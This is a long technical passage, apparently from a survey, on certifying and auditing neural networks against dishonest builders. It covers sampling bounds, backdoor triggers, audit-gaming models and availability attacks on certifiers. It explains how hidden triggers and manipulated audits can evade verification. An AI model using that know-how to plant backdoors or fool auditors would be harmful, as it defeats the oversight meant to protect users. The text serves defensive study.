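The auditor could also try to make each certified region as large as possible. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) computes the distance from a given centre to the nearest input that breaks the specification, which gives the radius of the largest safe ball around that centre. It then moves the centre and repeats, building up a collection of balls. On a power-grid network with three inputs, the largest L∞ ball it found around a fixed centre had a radius of 16.24, compared with 4.52 for a cruder estimate based on the network's Lipschitz constant.

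On MNIST, most of the balls they found had a radius below 0.07. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one such ball fills less than 10⁻⁶⁶⁹ of the input space. Balls this small around different test images also don't overlap. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the L∞ distance from each MNIST test image to its closest neighbour, and the smallest distance was 0.33. Balls of radius 0.07 around even that closest pair would be 0.19 apart.

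In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022), Geng, Le and colleagues found that the verified regions around reference inputs were usually too small to help verify the inputs in a test set. They proposed defining a region by which of the network's neurons are active and which are inactive. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) illustrates the idea with ACAS Xu. The inputs for which the right advice is "weak left" form an irregular shape. Boxes around three reference points fill it poorly, but an activation pattern can follow it more closely.

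Activation patterns are a poor choice if the builder is dishonest, because the builder decides what happens inside the network. In the rewritten version of the tent, the outer ReLU is inactive at every checked rating and active only between 7.7 and 8.3. If the auditor takes the pattern from the checked ratings, the region includes only ratings where that ReLU is inactive. This excludes exactly the ratings where the network misbehaves, so a proof about the region would succeed.

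### From volume to probability

Volume is also the wrong measure for images. A point picked uniformly at random from the cube of possible images will look something like television static. Photographs occupy a negligible part of the cube, so a network could be verified on 99% of the volume and still misbehave on every photograph.

Ideally, an auditor would check a network on every reasonable input. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) states this aim but does not pursue it directly, because nobody can define what counts as a reasonable input to a network that reads handwritten digits. The paper instead uses perturbation sets around test images, assuming that anything close to a real digit is also reasonable. Because the test images are samples of real data, they support statistical conclusions about inputs the auditor did not sample.

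Suppose the auditor draws n inputs independently from D, the distribution of real inputs, and tries to certify each of them. Let p be the probability that a new input from D would fail. The chance that all n pass is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If p is large, a clean result is very unlikely. The value of p at which a clean result has a probability of exactly 5% is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \le \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

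If all n inputs earn certificates, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 certificates and 0.03% for 10,000. The 95% describes the procedure, in which a network with a larger p would earn all n certificates less than one time in twenty. Marzari and colleagues use the same reasoning to decide how many samples to draw from each box. To show with confidence 1 − δ that at least a fraction R of a box is pure, they need n ≥ ln δ / ln R samples without a failure. With their settings of δ = 0.001 and R = 0.995, they need 1,379 samples.

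This bound doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network, so it works for images, where the checked regions can't cover a meaningful share of the input space's volume. The auditor only needs to be able to sample from D.

A random certificate check is also more likely to detect the tent than an ordinary test. If loan ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 10, an ordinary test detects the tent only when it lands on one of the wrongly refused ratings, which make up 3% of the range. An auditor would need 99 random tests for a 95% chance of detecting it. A certificate of radius 0.5 fails anywhere between 7.34 and 8.64, which is 13% of the range, so 22 random checks give the same chance. The auditor still has to distinguish these failures from the expected ones near 5.

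The bound does not limit how often the network mislabels inputs, because a certificate proves only that the label stays the same within the radius. If the loan classifier refused everyone above 7, the check at 9 would still pass. The auditor should find the correct label for each sample and count a pass only if the network is both correct and certified. Then p includes every real input that the network mislabels or labels differently from another input within the radius.

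A tenfold improvement in the bound takes ten times as many certificates, so the time needed for each one matters. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen built a verifier that checks similar inputs together. On average, it was 2.3 times as fast as checking them one by one, and in the best case it cut a 24-hour job to 6 hours.

### When some checks fail

No image classifier in the competition results came close to passing every check. When only a few samples fail, the auditor can use the same method to find the value of p at which that many failures or fewer would have a probability of 5%. For large n, the bound rises from 3/n with no failures to about 4.7/n with one, 6.3/n with two and 17/n with ten.

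With many failures, it is simpler to use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate exceeds the observed one by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}},$$

or about 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 samples. The CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 66.04% failed on 33.96% of its test images. If those images had been a fresh random sample, the true failure rate would be at most about 35.2%. The margin now shrinks with the square root of n, so it takes four times as many samples to halve it.

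The margin is a smaller problem here than the failure rate. About a third of real images fail, and testing more images won't change that. A backdoor that affected 1% of ordinary images would account for about 100 of the 3,396 failures, and those 100 would look much like the rest. The auditor can study a failure only if the verifier found a counterexample rather than timing out.

### Triggers that never occur in the data

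A clean result is evidence about inputs from D, but the builder can choose a trigger that D does not contain. Let q be the probability that an input from D has a perturbation set that overlaps the harmful region. The chance that n random checks all miss the region is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in a million, 10,000 checks will all miss it 99% of the time. If q is zero, no number of checks will find the region.

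This doesn't contradict the 3/n bound, because almost every real input would still get a certificate. But someone who knows the trigger chooses an input deliberately instead of drawing it from D, as the applicant in the bank example does by asking for 20,013. The harm depends on how many people use the trigger, which the bank can't learn from its past applications.

The audit can catch such a trigger only if the trigger is small enough to fit inside the perturbation sets around ordinary inputs, which makes q nonzero. Otherwise, the auditor has to sample from a wider range of inputs than the recorded data.

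### Sampling from a model of the inputs

A generative model is one possible source. It is a network G that turns a list of random numbers, called noise, into an image. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, connected a generative model for each class to the input of a classifier C and defined a global form of robustness. The classifier is (ε, δ)-robust if, for every class c,

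$$\Pr_{x}\big[\,\text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x-x'\| \le \varepsilon:\; C(G_c(x')) = c\,\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here x is the noise, so the perturbation set contains similar noise values, not similar pixels. A small change in the noise might tilt a digit or thicken a stroke. To check the property, the auditor draws many noise values, certifies the combined network around each one, and counts the passes. With about 10,000 samples, the auditor can estimate the pass rate to within one percentage point.

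The definition only makes sense if the generative model produces a wide variety of images, if nearly all of them are realistic, and if similar noise gives similar images. Fijalkow and Gupta tested realism by showing 100 generated digits to five people, who correctly identified 96. The other four were unrecognizable or misidentified, so even a classifier as good as a person would score only about 96% on this generator's images.

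Fijalkow and Gupta compared eight digit classifiers, all of which scored above 99% on the standard test set. The classifiers scored between 97.8% and 99.6% on images from a generator trained on ordinary digits, but between 92.8% and 97.7% when the generator had also been trained on rotated, slanted and shifted digits. Two generators trained in the same way on separate sets of digits gave nearly identical results. The scores seem to depend on the kinds of variation in the generator's training data, and much less on the particular images in it.

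These scores are for single generated images. The full robustness check was too slow for Fijalkow and Gupta to run, because one certificate took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes. At a minute each, 10,000 certificates would take about a week. They searched for counterexamples instead and found some within a minute.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, prefer to describe the inputs with a probabilistic program, which produces an example of a given class through random choices that depend on each other. For a handwritten letter, the program might choose the strokes, then their positions, then the thickness of the pen. Experts can build their knowledge of the subject into the program's structure. Li and colleagues considered sampling uniformly from the whole input space but rejected it because the counterexamples might not be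 meaningful.

Their guarantee around each sample is weaker than a certificate. They accept an input if the share of its neighbourhood that the network mislabels, estimated by sampling, is below a threshold. Part of the estimate assumes that the score margin roughly follows a normal distribution within the neighbourhood. This may be reasonable for an honestly trained network, but a builder can easily violate it with a narrow tent. An auditor who suspects the builder would do better to keep the program as a source of inputs and run a sound verifier around each one.

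Both methods depend on a decision about which inputs are meaningful. In Fijalkow and Gupta's method, that depends on the training images and how the generator learned from them, while in Li and colleagues' method, experts decide. But a builder's trigger doesn't have to be meaningful. A generator that has only seen ordinary digits will almost never draw one with a particular pattern of dots in the corner, and a programmer will include that pattern only after thinking of it. Generators also usually start from fewer noise values than there are pixels, in which case the images they can draw have zero volume in the space of images. This leaves the builder many other images to use as triggers.

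### When the builder has seen the test

The 3/n bound also requires that the network not depend on the samples, because the formula (1 − p)ⁿ assumes that p is fixed before the auditor draws them. A builder who knows the n inputs in advance can choose a network that passes on exactly those inputs but has a very high p, which is the robust memorization task again.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can do well on audited inputs and very badly on others. In the audits studied, the provider keeps the model secret and uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that convinces the auditor that a result is correct without revealing the model. A cryptographic commitment prevents the provider from swapping the model later. Luck and colleagues produced models that scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh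 data from the same distribution. In fairness tests, they produced models with almost no difference between groups on the audit data and close to the largest possible difference on other data.

The proofs correctly established how the model performed on the audit data, much as a valid certificate establishes stability around a checked input. The manipulation still worked when the provider knew only a small part of the audit data, and standard statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data often failed to detect it.

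The main experiments used decision trees on tables of personal and financial data, and the results for neural networks are preliminary. But there is little reason to expect neural networks to be safer, because they can easily fit arbitrary labels. Luck and colleagues also reviewed nine published schemes for this kind of audit and judged six to be at least partly vulnerable. Three are vulnerable as described. The other three don't fully specify the procedure, but their descriptions suggest using public datasets, which would make them vulnerable.

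The remedy is to get the order right. The provider commits to the model, the auditor then draws fresh test data, and only after that does the provider prove how the model performs on it. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t and accepts the model if the error on n fresh samples is at most t + δ. Luck and colleagues prove that a model whose true error is above t + 2δ will pass with a probability of no more than about

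$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

With 10,000 samples and δ = 0.02, this is less than 0.1%. Getting the same assurance with δ = 0.01 takes 40,000 samples.

An auditor who receives the parameters can follow the same order without cryptography by keeping a copy of the network, collecting the test inputs afterwards, and checking that the copy matches the deployed network. Finding inputs that the builder hasn't seen is harder. Every builder has access to the CIFAR-10 test images, so when the builder is untrusted, certified accuracy on those images supports no conclusion about other images, however many are tested. Luck and colleagues also conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it reuses data that the provider has largely learned from earlier audits.

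Fresh data would have exposed their models quickly. A model that is right 30% of the time has less than a one in 100,000 chance of getting ten fresh samples all right. A backdoor with a trigger outside the data is different, because its builder only needs to know what ordinary inputs look like and doesn't need to see the test.

### Can better questions beat random ones?

An auditor might hope to learn more by choosing each input based on earlier results than by sampling at random. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies this for fairness audits in which the auditor can only submit inputs and see the model's outputs. The provider announces what class of models it uses. After the audit, it may switch to any other model in that class that gives the same outputs on the audited inputs. The auditor wants to choose inputs that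 minimize how much such a switch can change the model's fairness.

They proved that if the class can fit every possible labelling of the inputs, no strategy does better than random sampling. This is because the answer to one question doesn't restrict the answer to any other, so earlier answers can't help the auditor choose the next question. A similar result holds if the class can fit every labelling with a limited number of errors. In experiments with common models for tabular data, classes with higher capacity, meaning those better at fitting random labels, were harder to audit.

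If the network is flexible enough, the same reasoning applies to certificates whose perturbation sets are far apart.

An auditor with access to the network's parameters has more information than one who sees only its answers. Katz and colleagues suggested analysing a network numerically before verification and starting with the regions where its outputs change most steeply. On the loan classifier, this would lead the auditor straight to the steep sides of the tent. It is less clear how well this would work on a network with thousands of inputs, since the auditor would first have to find the steep regions.

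When the provider keeps the model private, the auditor can at least conceal which answers matter. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) considers audits in which the provider can recognise the audit questions and answer them falsely. Very few false answers may be enough to hide a difference between groups. For example, with 400 questions divided equally between two groups, a provider can hide an excess difference of one percentage point by changing two answers.

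The protocol first makes the provider answer many more questions than the auditor will check. The auditor then retrieves the answers to a secret random selection, using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that prevents the provider from learning which answers the auditor reads. Since the provider doesn't know which answers the auditor will check, it has to falsify many more of them to manipulate the audit. The auditor also includes a few questions whose true answers it already knows, and it detects the manipulation if any of those answers are changed.

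In simulations, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection without increasing the number of answers the auditor saw. The chance remained very small for a dataset in which one group made up only 8% of the candidates, even with 50 known answers. These figures may be somewhat optimistic because they assume the provider changes the number of answers that a theorem shows is enough to pass with 80% probability, and fewer might be enough. The provider also sees every candidate question, so the auditor gains nothing against a trigger that none of the candidates contains.

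## Which triggers does the choice of perturbation rule out?

A trigger that never occurs in ordinary data can still fail an audit if it is a small enough change to an ordinary input. Write the trigger as a function g that turns an input x into its triggered version g(x), and let S(x) be the perturbation set around x. If there is a certificate at x, then

$$g(x) \in S(x) \;\Rightarrow\; N(g(x)) = N(x).$$

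A single certificate at x rules out every trigger whose change to x stays inside the perturbation set, so the auditor doesn't have to know g or even suspect that it exists. The certificate doesn't cover triggers that take x outside the set, and the triggered input may even have its own certificate for the wrong label.

Whether a trigger falls within the set of changes a check covers depends on which changes the auditor allows, and it can vary from one input to the next. For example, a white patch greatly changes a photograph of a forest but barely changes a photograph of snow.

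### A white patch

A trigger that turns a 5 by 5 pixel square from black to white in a 32 by 32 colour image changes 75 colour values, three per pixel, from 0 to 1. An L∞ radius of 8/255 lets each value change by at most about 0.03, and each of the trigger's changes is about 32 times that limit. The L2 norm of the whole change is √75, or about 8.7.

L2 certificates don't reach nearly that far. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 44.3% at a radius of 0.75 and at most 12.5% at a radius of 2. On ImageNet, a standard set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) improved on earlier methods of the same kind by up to 8% at a radius of 1. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of L2 size √3, or about 1.7, and *Blind Backdoors in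 Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) shows that a single pixel can activate a backdoor planted in an ImageNet network.

A patch specification instead lets an attacker pick any 5 by 5 square and put anything in it, while every other pixel stays fixed. The square has 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions, so the perturbation set is a union of 784 boxes, each with 75 free values and 2,997 fixed ones. One of those boxes contains the white patch, wherever the builder put it. *CertMask* (2025) tests certificates of this kind on CIFAR-10 with patches that cover 2.4% of the image, the same share as a 5 by 5 square.

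One way to get such certificates is to hide parts of the image. A defence called PatchCleanser uses a set of masks arranged so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. It certifies an image if the network gives the right label with every pair of masks in place. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applies PatchCleanser to traffic signs, again with patches that cover 2.4% of the image. This takes 666 runs of the network per image. PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of the images with one normally trained network and 4.8% with another, but 53.5% and 60.0% with networks trained to cope with masks.

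These certificates apply to the network and the masks together. The network alone may still respond to the patch, so the auditor has to make sure the masks stay in place after the audit.

### A change in brightness

A trigger that brightens the whole image makes a small change to every value instead of a large change to a few. If it adds b to each of the 3,072 values without pushing any past the maximum, its L∞ size is b and its L2 size is b√3072, or about 55b. Brightening by 5/255 is inside the L∞ set of radius 8/255, but its L2 size is 1.09, just too large for a radius of 1. Brightening by 0.1, or about 26 colour steps, is outside both sets.

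The auditor can write a specification for brightness alone, such as all images x + b with b between −0.1 and 0.1. Only b varies, so the verifier can treat it as the network's only input and split its range into short intervals. This is far easier than handling 3,072 free values, but the specification leaves out even simple changes such as brightening only the left half of the image.

The table shows which specifications contain each change. The numbers in brackets are the size of the change in that norm.

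| Change to a 32 × 32 colour image | L∞ radius 8/255 | L2 radius 1 | Any 5 × 5 patch | Uniform brightness, up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 patch, black to white | outside (1) | outside (8.66) | inside | outside |
| One pixel, black to white | outside (1) | outside (1.73) | inside | outside |
| 5 × 5 patch, brighter by 8/255 | inside (0.031) | inside (0.27) | inside | outside |
| Whole image, brighter by 5/255 | inside (0.020) | outside (1.09) | outside | inside |
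| Whole image, brighter by 0.1 | outside (0.1) | outside (5.54) | outside | inside |

A certificate in one norm implies a certificate in another, and Cullen and colleagues work out the conversion. An L∞ certificate of radius ε implies an L2 certificate of the same radius, because no single value can change by more than the L2 norm of the change. An L2 certificate of radius r implies an L∞ certificate of radius only r/√d, where d is the number of input values. An L2 radius of 1 therefore converts to an L∞ radius of about 4.6/255 for a small colour image, and to less than one colour step (1/255) for an ImageNet photograph with about 150,000 values. The converted set always lies inside the set that the verifier checked, so converting a certificate never rules out additional triggers.

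Real lighting changes are less uniform than x + b, which shifts every pixel by the same amount. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a model, learned from examples, that turns dim photographs of traffic signs into bright ones. Classifiers trained with it did 10% to 20% better than ordinary ones on bright signs. An auditor could certify a network over the outputs of such a model, which would cover much more realistic changes, but only the kinds of lighting the model had learned.

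### An object in the scene

Some triggers, like the street in the loan example, require no change to the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call a backdoor semantic if its trigger, such as a car in a rare colour, already occurs in some unmodified inputs. They also planted a backdoor that made a network classify every film review containing a certain name as positive.

Similar triggers work on systems that control robots or other agents. For robot models, *FlowHijack* (2026) proposes triggers such as an upturned cup, an open drawer or a potted plant in the background. In *TrojanWorld* (2026), the trigger is a magenta sphere that appears in the agent's ordinary camera view for a limited time. The attacker edits no pixels, so the attack has no perturbation budget. Physical triggers are less dependable than digital ones. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision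 Domain* (2025), sunglasses, stickers and Post-it notes can be very effective, but their effect varies with placement, viewpoint and image quality.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the sizes of two ImageNet changes comparable to adding the potted plant to a photograph without one. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple was a change with an L2 size of 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry was a change of size 22. Both are about ten times the larger certified radii above. Two real photographs of the same room would probably differ by even more, since the camera and the light would have moved slightly.

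A patch specification with a large enough square would cover a plant pasted into an otherwise identical photograph, but not a new photograph of the room with the plant in it. No norm-based set of practical size around the old photograph contains the new one either, so the new one remains unchecked.

### What adversarial training showed

Experiments with adversarial training suggest that training against different perturbations removes different triggers. Gao and colleagues removed a checkerboard patch by training against pixel shifts, but not by moderate L∞ training. They found the reverse for a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended into the whole photograph. This trigger worked 98% of the time after ordinary training, under 5% after L∞ training with a radius of only 4/255, and about 80% after training against pixel shifts.

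They then trained against both kinds of change at once. Across seven triggers on CIFAR-10, the average success rate fell from 97% to 2.4%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 94% to 82%. The results were worse on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where one blended trigger still worked 23% of the time and average accuracy fell from 76% to 56%.

Both triggers lie outside the perturbation sets used in the training that defeated them. If the blended picture makes up a tenth of the final image, it can change a pixel value by up to 0.1, more than six times the L∞ radius of 4/255 used in training. Small shifts in pixel positions can't draw a checkerboard on a photograph of a horse. Gao and colleagues suggest that the shifts distort the trigger during training, which keeps the network from relying on it. This is an effect on what an honestly trained network learns from poisoned data.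 A certificate doesn't change what the network learns, and one with the same L∞ radius does not rule out the blended picture.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks can have triggers that nobody planted. It reported 315 such triggers in 56 normally trained networks downloaded from the internet. One trigger, a patch covering 0.9% of an ImageNet photograph, made a network give the same wrong label to 94% of 50,000 test images. In a network that classifies film reviews, the single word "tomatoes" reversed the classification of 90% of the reviews.

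Tao and colleagues also examined five ImageNet networks adversarially trained with different L2 radii. At the smaller radii, they still found patches that worked more than 70% of the time. At a radius of 5, the patch had to exceed their size limit for a valid trigger, but the network's accuracy on clean images was only 56%, compared with 76% for a normal network. Triggers that altered the image's style instead of adding a patch showed no steady trend. They worked 20% of the time on the network trained with a radius of 1 and 60% of the time at a radius of 3.

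Given these results, an auditor whose check finds a working trigger has good reason to reject the network, but only weak evidence that the builder planted the trigger.

Gao and colleagues failed to design a backdoor that would survive L∞ training, but *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) later reported one that does. Its trigger is itself a kind of adversarial perturbation. Adversarial training made three types of CIFAR-10 network more robust to ordinary attacks without lowering the backdoor's success rate. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) explains that newer defences search for a stand-in for the trigger, such as one perturbation that works on every image, and train the network to ignore that rather than arbitrary adversarial noise.

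Certificates against poisoned training data depend on the specification in the same way. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) defines a perturbation set that covers both the training data and the test input, with separate limits on how many training examples the attacker corrupts, how far their features and labels change, and how far the test input changes. The certificate does not cover a trigger that exceeds the limit on the test input. The limits on training data only make sense for an attacker who supplies some of the data, because a dishonest builder can ignore them.

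### Why the auditor can't simply enlarge the radius

The white patch is too big for the usual perturbation sets, and the auditor would need a radius of 1 to include it in an L∞ set. That set would contain every possible image, so no useful classifier could pass.

An L2 set large enough to contain the patch would also contain pictures that really do show something else. The patch fits within a radius of only 8.66, but a set of that radius also contains every image that differs from the original by up to 39/255 in all 3,072 values at once. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which L∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and changes of 32/255 were enough to blend one class into another.

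The loan classifier has the same problem in one dimension. A check at a rating of 7 with a radius of 2.5 covers ratings from 4.5 to 9.5, so the network can be certified only if it approves applicants rated 4.5, whom it should refuse. In general, let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different correct label. If the radius is larger than ε\*(x), the network can be certified at x only if it misclassifies some input within that radius.

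Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST with a published network that had a certified accuracy of 87% at an L∞ radius of 0.4. They used a program to alter 100 random test digits within that radius, trying to turn each into a different digit, then asked people what they saw. The network kept the original label for 96% of the altered digits, as its certified accuracy would suggest, but its label matched the human label for only 63%. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. People agreed on a new label for 88% of these, and the network matched the human label only 12% of the time.

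Limiting the number of altered pixels is no safer. In a separate attack that did this, the successful changes altered a median of 25 pixels, as many as the 5 by 5 patch contains. A specification that allowed any 25 pixels to change would therefore be too broad for many digits. The patch specification allows fewer changes because the pixels must form one square, but even a small square might turn a 3 into an 8 on a speed-limit sign.

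The standard radius for CIFAR-10 may be too large for some images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their best network with an L∞ radius of 8/255 and fooled it on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to label the altered images. From their answers, the researchers judged that 727 no longer fitted the original label. Some of these had become ambiguous, but in 39% of them most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The study was small and the attack was aimed at one network, but the results suggest that a network that labels images correctly should fail the check on a few per cent of the test images.

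An ideal replacement for the L∞ or L2 norm would place every image with the same correct label as x closer to x than any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label a new image correctly by looking up its nearest labelled neighbour.

An auditor therefore does better to check several narrow specifications than one wide one, because each can be as large as its own kind of change allows. For example, a brightness check can cover a shift of 0.1 in every value, which would be far too large as an L∞ radius. However, each kind of change needs its own set of proofs, and a builder who knows which specifications will be checked can look for a trigger that none of them covers.

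### Are norm-based certificates still worthwhile?

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that these checks are still worthwhile. They regard robustness to small norm-bounded changes as a minimum requirement for networks in security-critical uses. They add that the same tools extend to other changes. For instance, a set of rotated images is not a norm ball, but a verifier can describe each rotation by its angle and limit that angle. They doubt that anyone can specify similarity of meaning in general. The auditor could use another network to test whether two images have the same meaning, but an attacker could then fool both networks at once.

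They also prove a guarantee about average performance. If the correct label never changes within ε of a real input, and an attacker may alter each input by up to ε, then the network's accuracy under attack is at least its certified accuracy. When the network labels an input correctly and has a certificate there, it gives the altered version the same label, which is still correct. The attacker can therefore cause errors only on inputs that lack a certificate or that the network already gets wrong.

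This argument holds even if the network's builder is dishonest, as long as the auditor estimates the certified accuracy on fresh inputs. But it assumes that the correct label doesn't change within the radius and that the attacker's changes stay within ε. The first assumption failed for the MNIST network, which had a certified accuracy of 87% but an accuracy of 63% on the altered digits. The second fails when someone puts a potted plant in front of the camera, because that changes the image by more than ε.

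The minimum-requirement argument also holds up reasonably well. At least around the checked inputs, certificates rule out the triggers that are hardest for a person to notice and leave the builder with more visible ones. How much that helps depends on whether anyone looks at the inputs. A guard may notice a strange sticker on a badge, but a photograph uploaded to an automated system might never be seen by anyone.

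Cullen and colleagues consider the same defence, that partial protection is better than none, and accept that certificates can improve security. But they worry that people will treat a "guarantee" as complete and neglect other precautions. That worry seems stronger when the builder is dishonest, because the builder has a reason to advertise the certificates and say little about the radius.

The claim that fares worst is Mangal and colleagues' argument that certification is mainly valuable as part of training, because the training can then shape the network to suit a fast verifier. They are less hopeful about certifying a finished network, noting that the best tools in a 2021 competition could need up to five minutes per input for a small network. But an auditor receives only the finished network from an untrusted builder. That builder can add a tent after certified training, unless the method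 limits the network's behaviour everywhere.

PatchCleanser certified less than 5% of the traffic-sign images until someone trained the networks for it. If an auditor keeps the choice of perturbation secret until the network arrives, honest networks will therefore fail along with dishonest ones. Announcing the choice in advance lets an honest builder train for it, but also shows a dishonest builder which triggers the certificates will not cover.

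## Does certifying each input at run time close the gap?

An auditor could not list every photograph of a room with a potted plant in advance, but a system could run the verifier on each one it receives. If it checks every input this way, the builder can no longer rely on the auditor having missed the inputs that trigger misbehavior. A triggered input can still do harm, because the system may refuse to answer or may return the wrong answer with a valid certificate.

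Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, call certification before deployment "offline" and certification in use "online". Offline certification measures the share of test inputs that receive a certificate, and this figure does not apply to inputs with a trigger absent from the test set. Online certification checks each input individually. If the verifier issues a certificate, the system returns the network's label. Otherwise, it abstains from labeling the input and hands it to a fallback, such as a person or a simpler program.

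Suppose the network gives the same label to every input within ε of an incoming input x′. If somebody made x′ by changing an original input x by at most ε, then x is also within ε of x′, so the network would have given it the same label and the change did not affect the answer. The certificate is equally valid if somebody changed x by much more than ε, so it does not guarantee that nobody manipulated the input, although Lorenz and colleagues describe it as such a guarantee.

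### What happens to a triggered input

Suppose the bank runs the verifier on every application, using the altered network that wrongly refuses ratings between 7.84 and 8.14. At a radius of 0.5, the verifier can't certify any rating from 7.34 to 8.64, so the bank sends those applications to a loan officer. This avoids errors in 3% of the rating range, but the bank loses automatic answers for 13% of it.

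At a radius of 0.1, the perturbation set is 0.2 wide, so it can fit inside the harmful interval, which is 0.3 wide. If an applicant's rating is between about 7.94 and 8.04, the network refuses every rating within 0.1 of it, so it wrongly refuses the applicant with a valid certificate.

In general, a wrong answer can have a certificate only if the network gives that answer throughout a whole ball of radius ε. The certificates from the audit limit where such a ball can be. Suppose x and x′ have different labels and each has a certificate of radius ε. If they were no more than 2ε apart, the point halfway between them would be within ε of both and would need both labels. So

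$$\|x - x'\| > 2\varepsilon.$$

Every rating between 7 and 9 is within 1 of a checked rating that has an "approve" certificate of radius 0.5, so no tent between 7 and 9, whatever its shape, can produce a certified refusal at that radius. But the gap between 3.5 and 6.5 is wide enough for a wrong decision to be certified. A network that approves everyone rated above 3.7, instead of above 5, passes all four of the auditor's checks. It approves an applicant rated 4.5, who should be refused, and that approval has a valid certificate of radius 0.5.

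The same inequality shows what run-time checks add against triggers of different sizes. The table applies when the network is locally robust at the original input and labels it correctly.

| Size of the trigger's change | Network alone | Network with run-time checks | Example on a 32 × 32 colour image |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to ε | correct label | correct label or abstention | whole image brighter by 5/255, L∞ radius 8/255 |
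| between ε and 2ε | any label | correct label or abstention | one pixel from black to white, L2 radius 1 |
| above 2ε | any label | any label or abstention | 5 × 5 patch from black to white, either radius |

With run-time checks, a trigger must therefore change the input twice as much to make the system return a wrong answer. However, even a small change may now make the system abstain.

Spaces with many dimensions have plenty of room for changes larger than 2ε. Two L∞ balls of radius ε overlap only if their centres are within 2ε of each other in every coordinate. A credit rating has one coordinate, but a small colour image has 3,072. If two images differ by more than 16/255 in any coordinate, the balls of radius 8/255 around them do not overlap. An audit with 10,000 certificates at that radius can rule out certified harm only within 16/255 of the checked images. Those regions fill less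 than 10⁻²⁷⁶⁵ of the volume of the cube of all possible images.

Baader and colleagues' theorem implies that a builder can place balls around triggered inputs in these gaps, give them any labels, and have even the simplest verifier certify them.

### Abstention as a target

An attacker may only want to force the system to abstain. Lorenz and colleagues tested this with two kinds of attacker. One trains the network and supplies it to the victim, like the dishonest builder here. The other can only add examples, making up 1% of the data, to an honest trainer's training set. Both can add a trigger, a small white patch in the corner, to images the network receives in use. Both want a network that keeps its accuracy and certificates on clean images, so that it passes the audit, but loses its certificates when the patch is present.

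The experiments used MNIST digits and a German dataset of traffic signs in 43 classes. The table below shows the percentage of test images that received a certificate, whether or not the network labeled them correctly. The poisoned networks in the table underwent certified training, which is meant to make a network easy to verify.

| Data and attacker | L∞ radius | Clean images, backdoored network | Triggered images, normal network | Triggered images, backdoored network |
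|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, dishonest builder | 0.03 | 96.3% | 96.5% | 17.0% |
| Digits, dishonest builder who also keeps labels correct | 0.05 | 94.1% | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Digits, poisoned data | 0.02 | 97.2% | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| Digits, poisoned data | 0.05 | 94.8% | 94.8% | 93.6% |
| Traffic signs, poisoned data | 0.005 | 82.2% | 83.0% | 40.8% |

The largest drop, 95 percentage points, is in the second row. That network still labelled 98.6% of the triggered digits correctly, so even an accuracy test that included the patch would not have revealed the problem. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2023), the published version, reports that the trigger can make the network unavailable for up to 100% of inputs.

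The choice of verifier made little difference. Most of the tests used auto_LiRPA, which is based on bound propagation, and a second verifier, DeepPoly, gave the same 33.8% for the network in the third row. The attack lowered accuracy on clean images by at most one point for the networks in the table. Traffic-sign networks without certified training lost up to about eight points, but an auditor who has never seen an unattacked version of the network has nothing to compare it with.

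Those networks were small. On a larger network with six convolutional layers, the verifier certified only 20% of clean traffic signs at a radius of 0.005, and the trigger cut this to 10%. A system built on that network would have relied mostly on its fallback even without an attack.

How much damage forced abstention does depends on the fallback. If the network costs c per input, the fallback costs C, and the system abstains on a share a of inputs, the average cost is

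$$c + aC.$$

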